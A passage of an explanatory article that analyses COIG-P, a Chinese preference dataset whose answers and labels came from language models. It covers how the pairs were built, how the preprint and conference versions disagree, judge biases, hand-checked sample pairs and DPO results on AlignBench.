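# COIG-P: a Chinese preference dataset labelled by language models

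## What COIG-P is and how its pairs were made

COIG-P (Chinese Open Instruction Generalist – Preference) is a dataset of about one million Chinese preference pairs, built for training chat models to give answers people prefer. Multimodal Art Projection (M-A-P), a donation-funded non-profit research community, released it in April 2025 with a preprint (Wu, Ren and colleagues, *COIG-P*, 2025). A revised version (Wu, Ren and colleagues, *COIG-P*, 2026) appeared in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. Large language models (LLMs) wrote all the answers in the dataset and decided which ones were better; no person labelled the training data. The preprint and the 2026 paper give the same counts for the dataset but describe differently how the pairs were made, and some of the differences affect what a pair in COIG-P means.

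### Preference pairs and what they train

A preference pair consists of one query and two answers, one marked as better ("chosen") and one as worse ("rejected"). Wu and colleagues give an exam puzzle as an example. A test has 29 questions. A right answer earns 5 points, a wrong answer loses 3, and a blank scores 0. Anyone with 15 or more right answers gets 10 extra points, and everyone else loses 5. Xiaozheng scored 60, and the task is to find the smallest number of questions he could have left blank. The chosen answer gives 3, which is correct (16 right, 10 wrong). The rejected answer gives 16, which also produces a score of 60 (13 right, none wrong) but isn't the smallest possible number of blanks.

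Many pairs are less clear-cut. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such labels as judgments rather than ground truth, since two reasonable annotators may disagree. An annotator can also be a judge model, which is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. In LLM-only annotation, all the labels come from judge models.

Developers can use preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a number reflecting how much people (or judge models) prefer it. The usual training method rests on the Bradley–Terry model of contests. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden strength p, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, turns this into

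P = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. If answer 1's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Training adjusts the rewards until the formula gives the chosen answers in the dataset a high probability of being preferred. The judges' marks in COIG-P use a different scale, from 1 to 10, so a two-point gap between marks does not mean an 88% chance.

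Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues' *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the chat model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how to rewrite the formula's reward in terms of the chat model's own probabilities, which removes the need for a separate reward model.

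### From checked instructions to unchecked preferences

The older COIG datasets hold instructions, which are queries each paired with one good answer for a model to imitate, and they took a lot of human work to make. For *Chinese Open Instruction Generalist*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2023) collected about 200,000 samples and hired 223 Chinese college students to filter, correct and rate them. They concluded that model-generated text needs more detailed manual checking. They also found that translating English datasets about values did not work well for Chinese. In English-speaking countries, they noted, people often encourage young adults to move out, while many Chinese-speaking families are happy for them to stay. So they took 50 questions from Chinese ethics textbooks and exams and expanded them into 3,000 samples.

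*COIG-CQIA* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2025) took the same approach on a smaller scale. Human reviewers re-examined all 45,173 of its samples, which came from forums, encyclopedias, exams and existing datasets. M-A-P's *COIG* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, also lists the much larger COIG-PC, which has 540 million rows. Ge Zhang and Chenghua Lin co-wrote both instruction papers and COIG-P. The move to labelling without people was therefore a change of method made partly by the same researchers who had argued for manual checks.

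Wu and colleagues used language models to label COIG-P so that they could build it at scale. The six earlier Chinese preference datasets they list range from 3,000 samples (Zhihu-Rlhf-3k) to 344,000 (a set they label HH-FLHF-CN), with Huozi, GPT-4-LLM, ZAKE and CVALUES in between. They complain that many of these datasets draw on a single source, such as the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and that the filtering was lax. By their tally, only the CVALUES team had trained a model on its data to show that the data helped. Paying people to compare answers instead would have been expensive, and annotators are inconsistent with one another.

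COIG-P's method draws on *UltraFeedback*, an English dataset by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023). They took 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and used GPT-4 to score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They gave GPT-4 the four answers together so that it would apply the same standard to each. In the 2025 COIG-P preprint, Wu and colleagues object that a single judge introduces its own bias and that four separate scores per answer make it hard to choose good pairs, so COIG-P uses a pool of judges and one overall score per answer.

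COIG-P has about three times as many preference pairs as UltraFeedback. Wu and colleagues list 1,006,000 pairs for COIG-P, and Cui and colleagues report 340,025 for UltraFeedback. The difference looks nearly sixteenfold in Wu and colleagues' table because the table gives UltraFeedback's 64,000 instructions instead of its pairs.

### Collecting and filtering the queries

The queries fall into six domains: Chat, Math, Logic, Code, Novel (continuing a story) and Role (playing a character). Wu and colleagues modelled these on the categories of AlignBench, the Chinese test on which they later measured their trained models. They wanted queries like those people actually ask. In their view, most Chinese instruction datasets lack such queries because their makers adapted them from older language-processing tasks. So they collected questions from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Baidu Zhidao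 and the discussion forum Baidu Tieba, and added items from China's civil-service aptitude tests.

The team also took queries from existing open datasets, translating English ones into Chinese. One source is HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Others supply olympiad problems, IQ puzzles and characters for role-play. The team does not report how many of the 92,784 queries came from each source, so it is unclear how much of COIG-P was originally in English. This would be useful to know, given Zhang and colleagues' earlier conclusions about translated data on values.

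The team removed near-duplicate queries using SentenceBERT, a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. When two queries had a similarity above 0.85, the team removed one at random. The 2025 preprint describes this step but doesn't give the threshold. Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, then scored each remaining query out of 10.

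The two versions of the paper first differ in how they describe the filtering of queries. In the 2025 preprint, the team scores queries by whether a typical user might ask them, discards those below 5, and then applies further rules to remove badly formed queries. In the 2026 paper, the cut-off is 6 and the criteria are harmlessness, helpfulness and accuracy. The team also says there that the prompt defines 6 as the pass mark, but the printed prompt contains no pass mark. Both procedures reportedly leave exactly 92,784 queries. Two different filters are unlikely to do that, so the team probably changed the description but kept the same data. It is unclear which cut-off the team used.

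The printed prompt also requires questions to be based on facts and contain nothing fictional, but two of the six domains, Role and Novel, consist of fiction. One query that was kept is a request for the model to speak as Ghost, a master criminal, and explain how to keep a crew loyal while planning a bank robbery. Either Qwen2-72B applied the prompt loosely or the team treated Role and Novel differently without mentioning it.

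### Fifteen answers and a mark for each

Fifteen models then answered each query: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V2, Doubao-Pro, GLM-4, Moonshot, Abab6.5, Baichuan 4, Qwen-Max, Qwen2-72B, Yi-Large and Yi-1.5-34B. Wu and colleagues used this many to get varied answers, since a single model tends to produce answers that resemble one another. They count nine of the fifteen as open-source, but most of the models listed were commercial services whose weights the public could not download. All fifteen date from 2024 or earlier, so the "better" answers in COIG-P are better only relative to other answers from models of that generation.

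Eight of the fifteen also served as judges: Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-V2, Doubao-Pro, GLM-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen2-72B and Moonshot. According to the 2026 paper, the team picked one judge at random for each query to mark its answers, which affects how far the marks can be trusted. In the 2025 preprint, the team says only that it selected eight models "to score the responses", which could mean that all eight marked every answer.

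Each domain has its own rubric, written in Chinese, with marks from 1 to 10:

- **Chat:** harmlessness, helpfulness, and whether the answer is correct and complete.
- **Math:** correctness, completeness, clarity and teaching value. An answer with the wrong final result can get 5 at most.
- **Logic:** harmlessness, helpfulness, rigour of the reasoning, and a correct conclusion.
- **Code:** harmlessness, correctness, completeness, code quality, and whether the program would run. The judge decides this last point by reading, as the team describes no step in which anyone executes the code.
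- **Novel:** harmlessness, coherence with the opening, language, creativity, and whether the passage feels finished.
- **Role:** harmlessness, staying in character, immersion, helpfulness and expressive language.

In every domain but Math, a harmful answer automatically gets a 1. The paper's full title refers to alignment with human values, but the rubrics contain little about them. Apart from harmlessness, the judges assess whether an answer is correct, useful and well written. None of the criteria concerns norms particular to Chinese-speaking societies, which the value samples in the first COIG were meant to cover.

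The prompts also have the judge mark one answer at a time, without rating separate aspects of it. Cui and colleagues had recommended rating several answers together and on separate aspects, because a judge that rates answers in isolation may shift its standard from one to the next.

### Turning marks into pairs

Wu and colleagues discard every answer that scores below 5, pair each remaining answer with every other, and keep the pairs whose scores differ by at least 2, a threshold they chose by experiment. The higher-scoring answer in each pair becomes the chosen one.

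A small invented example shows how the rule works. Suppose a query has five answers, with marks of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. The 4 goes. The other four can form six pairs, with these gaps:

| Pair (invented marks) | Gap | Kept if the gap must be at least 2 | Kept if it must be more than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | 1 | no | no |
| 8 and 6 | 2 | yes | no |
| 8 and 5 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 7 and 6 | 1 | no | no |
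| 7 and 5 | 2 | yes | no |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | no | no |

The 2025 preprint and the 2026 paper are both inconsistent about whether a pair is kept when its scores differ by exactly 2 points. In the text of the 2026 paper, the chosen answer must be at least 2 points ahead, but the pipeline diagram shows gaps of exactly 2 being discarded. In the 2025 preprint, the gap must exceed the threshold, but the passage on choosing that threshold describes discarding only gaps below it. Gaps of exactly 2 must be common, since the judges give whole marks, at least where the prompt demands them. Anyone rebuilding the dataset from the description could therefore end up with a very different number of pairs depending on which sentence they follow.

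The versions also differ on how answers were paired. In the 2025 preprint, the team samples two answers at random for each query and checks the gap between their scores. Taken literally, that gives at most one pair per query, or 92,784 in all, but the dataset has eleven times as many. Repeated sampling could explain the difference, but according to the same preprint, the team formed pairs "across all available responses" when it tested thresholds on 1,000 queries. The team very probably matched every answer with every other from the start, as in the 2026 paper.

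The rule that drops answers below 5 is more puzzling, because it appears only in the 2026 paper. It makes a large difference to the number of pairs. In the invented example, keeping the 4 would raise that number from three to six under "at least 2", and from one to three under "more than 2". The rule also means that every rejected answer scores at least 5, and the Chat rubric labels a 5 or 6 "High", for answers that are correct and helpful with minor flaws. A model trained on COIG-P would therefore mostly see a good answer next to a decent one. This may be an advantage. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if all rejected answers are obviously bad, a model may learn coarse habits of format or refusal and miss finer points such as truthfulness.

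The printed samples do not look like the product of such a rule, however. The rejected answer to the exam puzzle reaches the wrong conclusion, which the Logic rubric puts in the lowest band. The rejected answer to the bank robbery query starts as "we", as if from inside the gang, but its second paragraph describes Ghost's planning and way of talking in the third person. The Novel query asks for a horror story of about 300 characters, and the rejected answer is a commentary on how the story's author builds suspense. A judge that followed the rubrics would probably have given each of these less than 5. The team does not print the marks, so the judges may have given them higher ones. But the same samples already appear in the 2025 preprint, which has no such rule, and the simplest reading is that at least part of the released data never went through it.

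### The resulting dataset

Both versions contain the same table of counts, which totals 1,006,946 pairs (the running text has 1,006,949). The last two columns here are calculated from the first two.

| Domain | Queries | Pairs | Share of pairs | Pairs per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37,323 | 702,398 | 69.8% | 18.8 |
| Math | 27,259 | 155,872 | 15.5% | 5.7 |
| Logic | 8,816 | 54,617 | 5.4% | 6.2 |
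| Code | 7,774 | 40,213 | 4.0% | 5.2 |
| Novel | 6,682 | 34,483 | 3.4% | 5.2 |
| Role | 4,930 | 19,363 | 1.9% | 3.9 |
| All | 92,784 | 1,006,946 | 100% | 10.9 |

Fifteen answers can form 105 different pairs, so the filters kept about 10% of the possible pairs overall, with 18% in Chat and under 4% in Role. Chat makes up 40% of the queries but 70% of the pairs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to Chat queries being relatively simple, without elaborating. If they did discard low-scoring answers, this explanation could be right, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers that remain. Fourteen answers can form 91 pairs, but seven can form only 21. Most models would score high enough on an easy question to have their answers kept. Many would get a hard mathematics problem wrong, and the Math rubric's cap of 5 would then exclude most of those answers.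 If low-scoring answers were not discarded, the explanation is weaker, because wrong answers to hard problems should produce many large score gaps.

A model trained on all of COIG-P without reweighting gets seven Chat pairs for every three pairs of other kinds, and about 36 Chat pairs for every Role pair. The million pairs are also not fully independent of one another. An average Chat query yields nearly 19 pairs from at most 15 answers, so the same answers recur across pairs, each time with the same score from the same judge.

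## How far labels made only by language models can be trusted

Wu and colleagues argue for LLM-only annotation mostly on grounds of cost. For *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 29 professional annotators label data for Chinese reward models, each comparing about 40 sets of three answers a day. Each set contains three pairs, so the same team would have needed about 290 working days to go through COIG-P's million pairs once. At the $13 an hour that Wu and colleagues paid their student annotators, the work would have cost about $870,000.

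Their complaint that human labels are inconsistent also has support. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students, all native Chinese speakers, independently compared the same 300 pairs of Chinese answers. Any two students agreed on only 77–80% of the pairs. Six language models labelled the same pairs, and each agreed with individual students on 74–90% of them. GPT-4 agreed with the three students on 79%, 84% and 89%. The models therefore agreed with a given student about as often as another student did, which is the best evidence for model labels in Chinese. The pairs may have been fairly easy, though, because the answers came from 65 models, some of them tiny, so strong answers must often have been paired with weak ones.

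### The check on 240 pairs

Wu and colleagues hired postgraduate students to check 240 randomly selected pairs, 40 from each domain. The students judged whether the chosen answer fitted human preferences better than the rejected one, and whether it was correct. They judged 218 of the 240 pairs (90.83%) to be good. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from those figures.

| Domain | Pairs judged good | Rate | Range |
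|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Code | 38 of 40 in each | 95% | 83–99% |
| Logic, Novel, Role | 36 of 40 in each | 90% | 77–96% |
| Math | 34 of 40 | 85% | 71–93% |
| All | 218 of 240 | 90.83% | 87–94% |

The ranges for Math and Chat overlap too much for the check to show that Math is worse, although that would be unsurprising. The overall rate also gives each domain equal weight, while Chat supplies 70% of the dataset's pairs. Weighting the domains by size raises the rate to about 93%, which would still leave about 70,000 bad pairs.

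A bigger problem is that the students apparently knew which answer the judge model had preferred, since they were asked whether "the chosen response" was better. People tend to agree with a label they have already seen. Jin and colleagues' students, who saw no labels, agreed with one another on at most 80% of pairs, so 91% agreement with a machine is suspiciously high. Part of the difference probably comes from COIG-P's minimum score gap, which removes pairs with similar scores, but it is unknown how much comes from the visible labels.

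It is also unclear how many students did the checking. The 2025 preprint describes two and the 2026 paper describes three, yet the rates for all six domains are identical. A third person's judgments would normally have changed at least one rate, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. Neither version reports how often the students agreed with each other.

### One judge for each query

Wu and colleagues used eight language models as judges to avoid the bias of a single one. But if only one of them scores the answers to each query, as in the 2026 paper, every pair in COIG-P still depends on one model's scores, like the pairs in UltraFeedback.

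The minimum score gap gives limited protection against a judge's bias, because the bias can itself produce the gap. Suppose two answers both deserve a 7, but the judge is biased towards the style of the first and gives it a 9. The gap is 2, so the pair enters the dataset with a preference that reflects only that bias. If all eight judges scored both answers and only one had this bias, the average gap would be 0.25 and the pair would be excluded.

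Drawing judges at random helps somewhat, because each judge handles only about 11,600 queries, roughly an eighth of the total. A chat model trained on the whole dataset should therefore pick up less of any one judge's quirks. The same judge also scores all the answers to a query, so a lenient judge does not distort the comparison between them. But random assignment does not make individual labels more reliable or remove quirks that all the judges share.

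Averaging the models' judgments would also fail to remove quirks they share. In Jin and colleagues' test, the models agreed with one another on 90–96% of pairs, more than they agreed with most of the people. That could mean the models are more careful than the students, or that they make the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) states in its subtitle that consensus between models "is not human alignment". Jin and colleagues had at least five models compare each pair, in both orders, but used only GPT-4's labels for their final dataset.

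### Judges that prefer their own answers, and longer ones

All eight COIG-P judges also wrote answers. Wu and colleagues say they avoided having a model score its own answers, but they don't explain how. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their description, because if one judge marks all fifteen answers to a query, one of those answers is its own. The team could have left that answer out, though they describe pairing all fifteen, or given it to another judge, which would mean applying two different standards within one query.

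Some language-model judges favour their own answers. But a judge may also give its own answers high marks because they are good, so studies need to separate bias from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's marks for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings for the same purpose. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained people rated each of the 5,364 answers, and the same nine models then acted as judges. The study's regression predicts a judge's mark from the human rating and separately estimates how much the judge adds for its own answers and for those of related models.

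GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both rated their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, and they also overrated other models from their own families. COIG-P uses GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 as judges, though Wu and colleagues do not name the version of Claude 3.5 in their list of judges. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

Keeping COIG-P's judges from scoring their own answers would not address the family effect, because GPT-4o would still score answers from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5, and Qwen2-72B would still score those from Qwen-Max. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats this as the remaining problem in panels where no judge scores itself. It cites work by Pombal and colleagues that found same-family preference in scoring with rubrics, the method COIG-P's judges use.

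More recent results are mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and all eight favoured their own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* reports no detectable family preference for Llama, Qwen3 or Sarvam-M, with effects within 0.04 standard deviations of zero. The bias therefore seems to depend a good deal on the judge and the task, and nobody has measured it for COIG-P's judges on COIG-P's queries.

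Language models may also favour longer answers. In Wen and colleagues' data, the answers GPT-4o preferred averaged 458 characters and the ones it rejected averaged 394, a difference of 16%. For the human annotators, the difference was under 2%. Both GPT-4o and the annotators tended to prefer the longer answer when the lengths were moderately different, but the annotators tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference was very large. Wu and colleagues describe no step that balances length, so a model trained on COIG-P may learn partly to write longer answers. GPT-4o also tended to prefer whichever answer came later, but this cannot have affected COIG-P because its judges see one answer at a time.

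### Two printed pairs, checked by hand

Two of the sample pairs that Wu and colleagues print have answers that anyone can verify.

The Logic pair is the exam puzzle from the previous section: 29 questions, a score of 60, and the smallest possible number of blanks. The chosen answer, 3, is correct, but the working is not. It assumes at least 15 right answers, so that the 10-point bonus applies, and gets 5x − 3y = 50 for x right and y wrong. The equation has three solutions that fit within 29 questions:

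- 10 right, 0 wrong, 19 blank
- 13 right, 5 wrong, 11 blank
- 16 right, 10 wrong, 3 blank

The chosen answer then compares 19, 11 and 3 and picks the smallest, but only the last solution has 15 or more right answers. In the other two, Xiaozheng would lose 5 points instead of gaining 10, and would score 45. The smallest number happens to belong to the one valid case, so the final answer is still correct. The rejected answer sets the problem up better, with separate equations for 15 or more right answers and for fewer, but reaches the wrong result.

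The Math pair is worse. The query concerns a set X and a family F of three-element subsets of X, such that any two elements of X appear together in exactly k of the triples. X splits into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and every triple in F has elements in both parts. The task is to prove that X has at most 4 elements. (As printed, the query splits F rather than X, which makes no sense and may be a translation slip. The chosen answer repeats it.)

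Let X have n elements, with a of them in X₁ and b in X₂. The chosen answer correctly counts kn(n − 1)/6 triples in F. It then gives C(a,3) + C(b,3) as an upper bound on this number, where C(a,3) is the number of ways to choose three elements from a. But that sum counts the triples lying entirely inside one part, which the problem excludes. The answer's final step is that the inequality must fail for n ≥ 5 because the left side grows much faster than the right. The left side is quadratic in n and the right side is cubic, so for large n the right side grows faster. For example, with k = 1, n = 10 and a = b = 5, the left side is 15 and the right side is 20, so the inequality holds.

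A correct proof is short. Every triple in F has two elements in one part and one in the other, so it contains two mixed pairs (one element from each part) and one unmixed pair. There must therefore be twice as many mixed pairs as unmixed pairs, counting each pair once for every triple it appears in. Since each pair appears in the same number of triples, k, the same ratio holds for the pairs themselves:

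ab = 2[C(a,2) + C(b,2)] = a² − a + b² − b.

Because a + b = n, this rearranges to n² − n = 3ab. The product ab is at most n²/4, so n² − n ≤ 3n²/4, which gives n ≤ 4.

The rejected answer is also flawed. It opens with a supposed example on six elements with k = 1, but elements 1 and 2 appear together in four triples. Yet if the team applied the 2026 rules to this pair, the chosen proof must have scored at least 7, which under the Math rubric is only for correct answers with complete working. A judge that scored mainly on the conclusion could easily make this mistake, because a proof question already includes the conclusion.

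Two examples are too few to estimate how common such errors are. A student checker could also miss this kind of error, especially if the student already knows which answer is supposed to be better.

### What happens when people do the labelling

Wen and colleagues compared human and model labels directly. Their training set, CheemsPreference, contains 37,618 comparisons labelled by people and 332,370 labelled by GPT-4o. Their test, CheemsBench, has 2,492 prompts, 1,346 from real users and the rest from open datasets. Annotators compared five answers to each prompt in overlapping sets of three. An algorithm then combined the comparisons into a ranking, treating answers as tied when the comparisons formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

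They then trained reward models from the same base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on different sets of labels. Accuracy below is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks the same way people did. The overall score combines accuracy with the share of prompts for which the model ranks every pair correctly.

| Training labels | Accuracy, open prompts | Accuracy, user instructions | Overall score |
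|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 85.2% | 82.3% | 0.647 |
| GPT-4o only | 77.8% | 74.3% | 0.549 |
| GPT-4o, filtered by a model trained on human labels | 83.7% | 82.1% | 0.632 |
| Human plus filtered GPT-4o | 85.7% | 83.2% | 0.657 |

The human labels produced the better reward model with about a ninth as many comparisons. Wen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to capture human preferences fully with AI-generated data, even at scale. GPT-4o was also less consistent than the human annotators. On the test prompts, 26–32% of its comparisons conflicted with the final ranking, against 20–22% of theirs. This weakens Wu and colleagues' argument about inconsistency, at least when the annotators are trained professionals following detailed guidelines.

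The comparison somewhat favours the human labels, because annotators following the same protocol produced both the training labels and the test. But the model trained on human labels also scored higher on RewardBench, an English test made by others (89.7% against 82.2%).

It is uncertain how much of this applies to COIG-P, because GPT-4o had to choose between answers of any quality, including very similar ones, while COIG-P keeps only pairs with a clear gap in marks. Wen and colleagues also found some evidence in favour of model labels. Of the existing datasets they tried, UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, produced the best reward model. It beat Huozi, a Chinese dataset labelled by people, by 4 percentage points on open prompts and almost 7 on user instructions. UltraFeedback is much larger, so scale can evidently make up for some loss of quality. The filtered results in the table suggest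 that a modest set of human comparisons can remove many of the errors from a large set of model labels. This would cost less than full human labelling, but Wu and colleagues did not try it.

### What "human values" means in COIG-P

The rubrics contain little about human values apart from harmlessness, and the dataset can teach little even about that. A pair that teaches a model to refuse needs a harmful query, one answer that declines and one that complies. Such a pair is very unlikely under the rules in the 2026 paper. If a harmful query got past the filter, the judge should give the complying answer a 1, and the rule against scores below 5 would remove that answer, so the refusal would have nothing to be paired with.

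The filter in the 2025 preprint has no harmlessness criterion, so the dataset can include more refusals. Even so, none of its six domains is devoted to ethics or safety. Wen and colleagues' benchmark has a safety section with categories for illegal behaviour, discrimination, violations of social norms and Chinese values.

The bank robbery query in COIG-P is an example of a doubtful request. The chosen answer is written in the role of Ghost, with headings on background checks, psychological control and keeping gang members from knowing about each other's work. Many people would accept this as fiction, and the judge evidently treated it that way. Neither the chosen nor the rejected answer refuses, so the pair trains a model to play the criminal convincingly.

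## Training chat models on the pairs and what the tests show

Wu and colleagues used DPO to train five existing chat models on COIG-P, and all five scored higher on AlignBench after training. The team also compared the full dataset with its individual domains and with rival Chinese datasets, but the tables for those comparisons contain a copying error that overstates COIG-P's results.

### How DPO learns from a pair

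DPO starts with two copies of the backbone. One stays frozen as a reference, and training changes the other. For a query x with a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(c|x) / π_ref(c|x) ) − log( π(r|x) / π_ref(r|x) ) ] ).

Here π(c|x) is the probability the model in training gives the chosen answer, and π_ref(c|x) is the probability the frozen copy gives it. The log of their ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The function σ is the one from the Bradley–Terry formula, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant β determines how far the model must move from the frozen copy before the loss becomes small.

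The two copies start out identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose training then raises the chosen answer's log-ratio to 5 and lowers the rejected answer's to −5. Multiplying the difference of 10 by a β of 0.1 gives 1, and since σ(1) = 0.731, the loss falls to 0.313. A difference of 10 means that the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown about 22,000-fold. The change per token is small, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). In answers of 400 tokens, each token's probability changes by little more than 1% on average.

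If the model had moved equally far in the wrong direction, the loss would be 1.313. DPO makes its largest updates on such pairs and smaller ones as the difference grows in the right direction.

The formula does not use the judges' marks, so a pair marked 9 and 5 counts as much as a pair marked 7 and 5. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. It can fall even if the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

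### The training runs

Two of the backbones are Alibaba's chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The other three come from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Infinity-Instruct series and are based on Qwen2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Wu and colleagues adjusted all the weights of each model in one pass through the data. They set β to 0.1 for every model. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment, was 1e-6 for Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 and 1e-7 for the others.

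These settings were chosen by experiment, but the COIG-P paper doesn't report which other values were tried or how they were compared. If AlignBench was used for this, the final scores are slightly inflated, because they come from the best of several attempts on the same test.

The reported computing time also differs between the two versions of the paper. The 2025 preprint reports about 400 hours on A800 graphics processors for each model and 2,000 in total, while the 2026 paper reports 800 and 4,000. The AlignBench scores in the two versions are identical to the second decimal, so the team almost certainly did not repeat the training. Either one of the estimates is wrong or the team counted the hours differently.

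### What AlignBench measures

*AlignBench* (Liu, Lei et al., 2023) contains 683 Chinese queries, drawn from an online chat service and from hard problems written by researchers. Liu, Lei and colleagues had three chat models answer the candidate queries and discarded the easier half. GPT-4 drafted a reference answer for each remaining query, and human annotators corrected it, searching the web for evidence when the query required knowledge.

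A judge model then receives the query, the reference and the answer being tested. It comments on the answer using criteria that depend on the category, then scores it from 1 to 10, with the reference counting as an 8.

The overall score is the average of a reasoning score and a language score. Reasoning covers mathematics (112 queries) and logic (92). Language covers 479 queries in six categories: basic language tasks, Chinese understanding, open-ended questions, writing, role play and professional knowledge. One logic query therefore counts four times as much as one professional-knowledge query.

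To check GPT-4's judging, Liu and colleagues had people mark 3,200 answers from eight models. The models' average marks from GPT-4 and from people had a correlation of 0.998. For individual answers the correlation was only 0.638, and GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two answers was better 75% of the time. The eight models ranged from GPT-4 itself to a 7-billion-parameter Chinese Llama 2, so the high correlation between average marks shows that GPT-4 can rank models of very different ability, but is much weaker evidence that it can detect a difference of a tenth of a point.

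Wu and colleagues used a newer judge, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which seems to give lower scores. ChatGLM3-6B scored 3.46 in their test, compared with 4.97 in Liu and colleagues' test. Wu and colleagues' scores can therefore be compared with one another, but not with published AlignBench results from the older judge.

### Results for the five backbones

| Backbone | Before | After | Gain | Reasoning | Language | Categories that fell |
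|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.90 | 6.02 | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.05 | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 5.35 | 5.47 | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.13 | 2 of 8 |
| Infinity-Instruct Qwen2-7B | 4.96 | 5.37 | +0.41 | +0.37 | +0.46 | none |
| Infinity-Instruct Llama3-8B | 3.83 | 4.30 | +0.47 | +0.55 | +0.40 | none |
| Infinity-Instruct Mistral-7B | 3.73 | 3.98 | +0.25 | +0.27 | +0.21 | 1 of 8 |

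These are the gains of 2% to 12% that Wu and colleagues report. The weaker models gained most, although the weakest, the Mistral model, gained less than the other two Infinity-Instruct models. All five models improved in mathematics, logic and role play. Only two improved in every category, although Wu and colleagues write that most did. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 0.12 points in basic language tasks, 0.12 in Chinese understanding and 0.14 in professional knowledge.

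Changes this small could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues report one run per model and no margins of error. AlignBench also has models answer the more creative queries with considerable randomness, so the same model would score slightly differently a second time. Suppose, as a rough guide, that a model's mark on a single query typically changes by about 2 points in either direction between tests. With AlignBench's weighting, the overall change would then have a 95% margin of about ±0.17. The gains of the three Infinity-Instruct models are larger than that, but the 0.12 gain of the two Qwen models is not. All five models improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The losses in single categories are too small to mean much, since each category has about a hundred queries or fewer.

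After training on COIG-P, the Infinity-Instruct version of Qwen2-7B scored 5.37, about the same as the 5.35 that Alibaba's own chat version, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, scored without it. COIG-P therefore only brought a weaker chat version of Qwen2-7B up to the level of one that was already available, and it added little to the better one.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a large model because they lacked the resources. The two strongest backbones improved only slightly, so a larger or newer model might benefit even less.

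### Choosing the minimum score gap

To choose the minimum gap of 2, Wu and colleagues trained the Infinity-Instruct version of Qwen2-7B on pairs from 1,000 queries, filtered at thresholds between 0 and 4. The AlignBench score generally rose up to a threshold of 2 and then gradually fell.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, found a similar rise and fall in English data labelled by people. Most preference datasets record a single verdict per pair. If 60% of people would prefer answer A, the dataset lists A as the winner, and training treats the pair the same as one on which 99% would agree. Lin and colleagues show mathematically that the resulting error shrinks when the difference in quality between the two answers is large and similar across pairs.

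To find such pairs, they train a first model on everything, measure how strongly it separates the two answers in each pair, and train again on the pairs with the widest separation. In their DPO test with Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the dataset's chosen answers. The model won 66.8% of the comparisons after training on all pairs and 73.6% after training on the top 60%. With randomly selected subsets, the best result was 62.2%. In their tests with reward models, performance tended to drop when they kept less than about half of the data. They suspect the pairs they kept teach too simple a preference.

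This supports using a minimum gap, but not the particular value of 2. Raising the threshold makes the labels cleaner but leaves fewer pairs to train on. Lin and colleagues used random subsets of the same size to separate the two effects. Wu and colleagues report no such control, so their scores may have fallen at thresholds above 2 only because 1,000 queries no longer supplied enough pairs. The full dataset has 93 times as many queries, so a stricter threshold might have worked better there.

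### The repeated row

Wu and colleagues ran two further comparisons on the Infinity-Instruct version of Qwen2-7B. In one, they trained it on each of COIG-P's six domains separately. In the other, they trained it on five rival Chinese datasets. Both tables include a row for the full COIG-P, with an overall score of 5.47. But in their main results, this backbone scored 5.37 after training on COIG-P. The 5.47 belongs to Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and so do all the other figures in the row:

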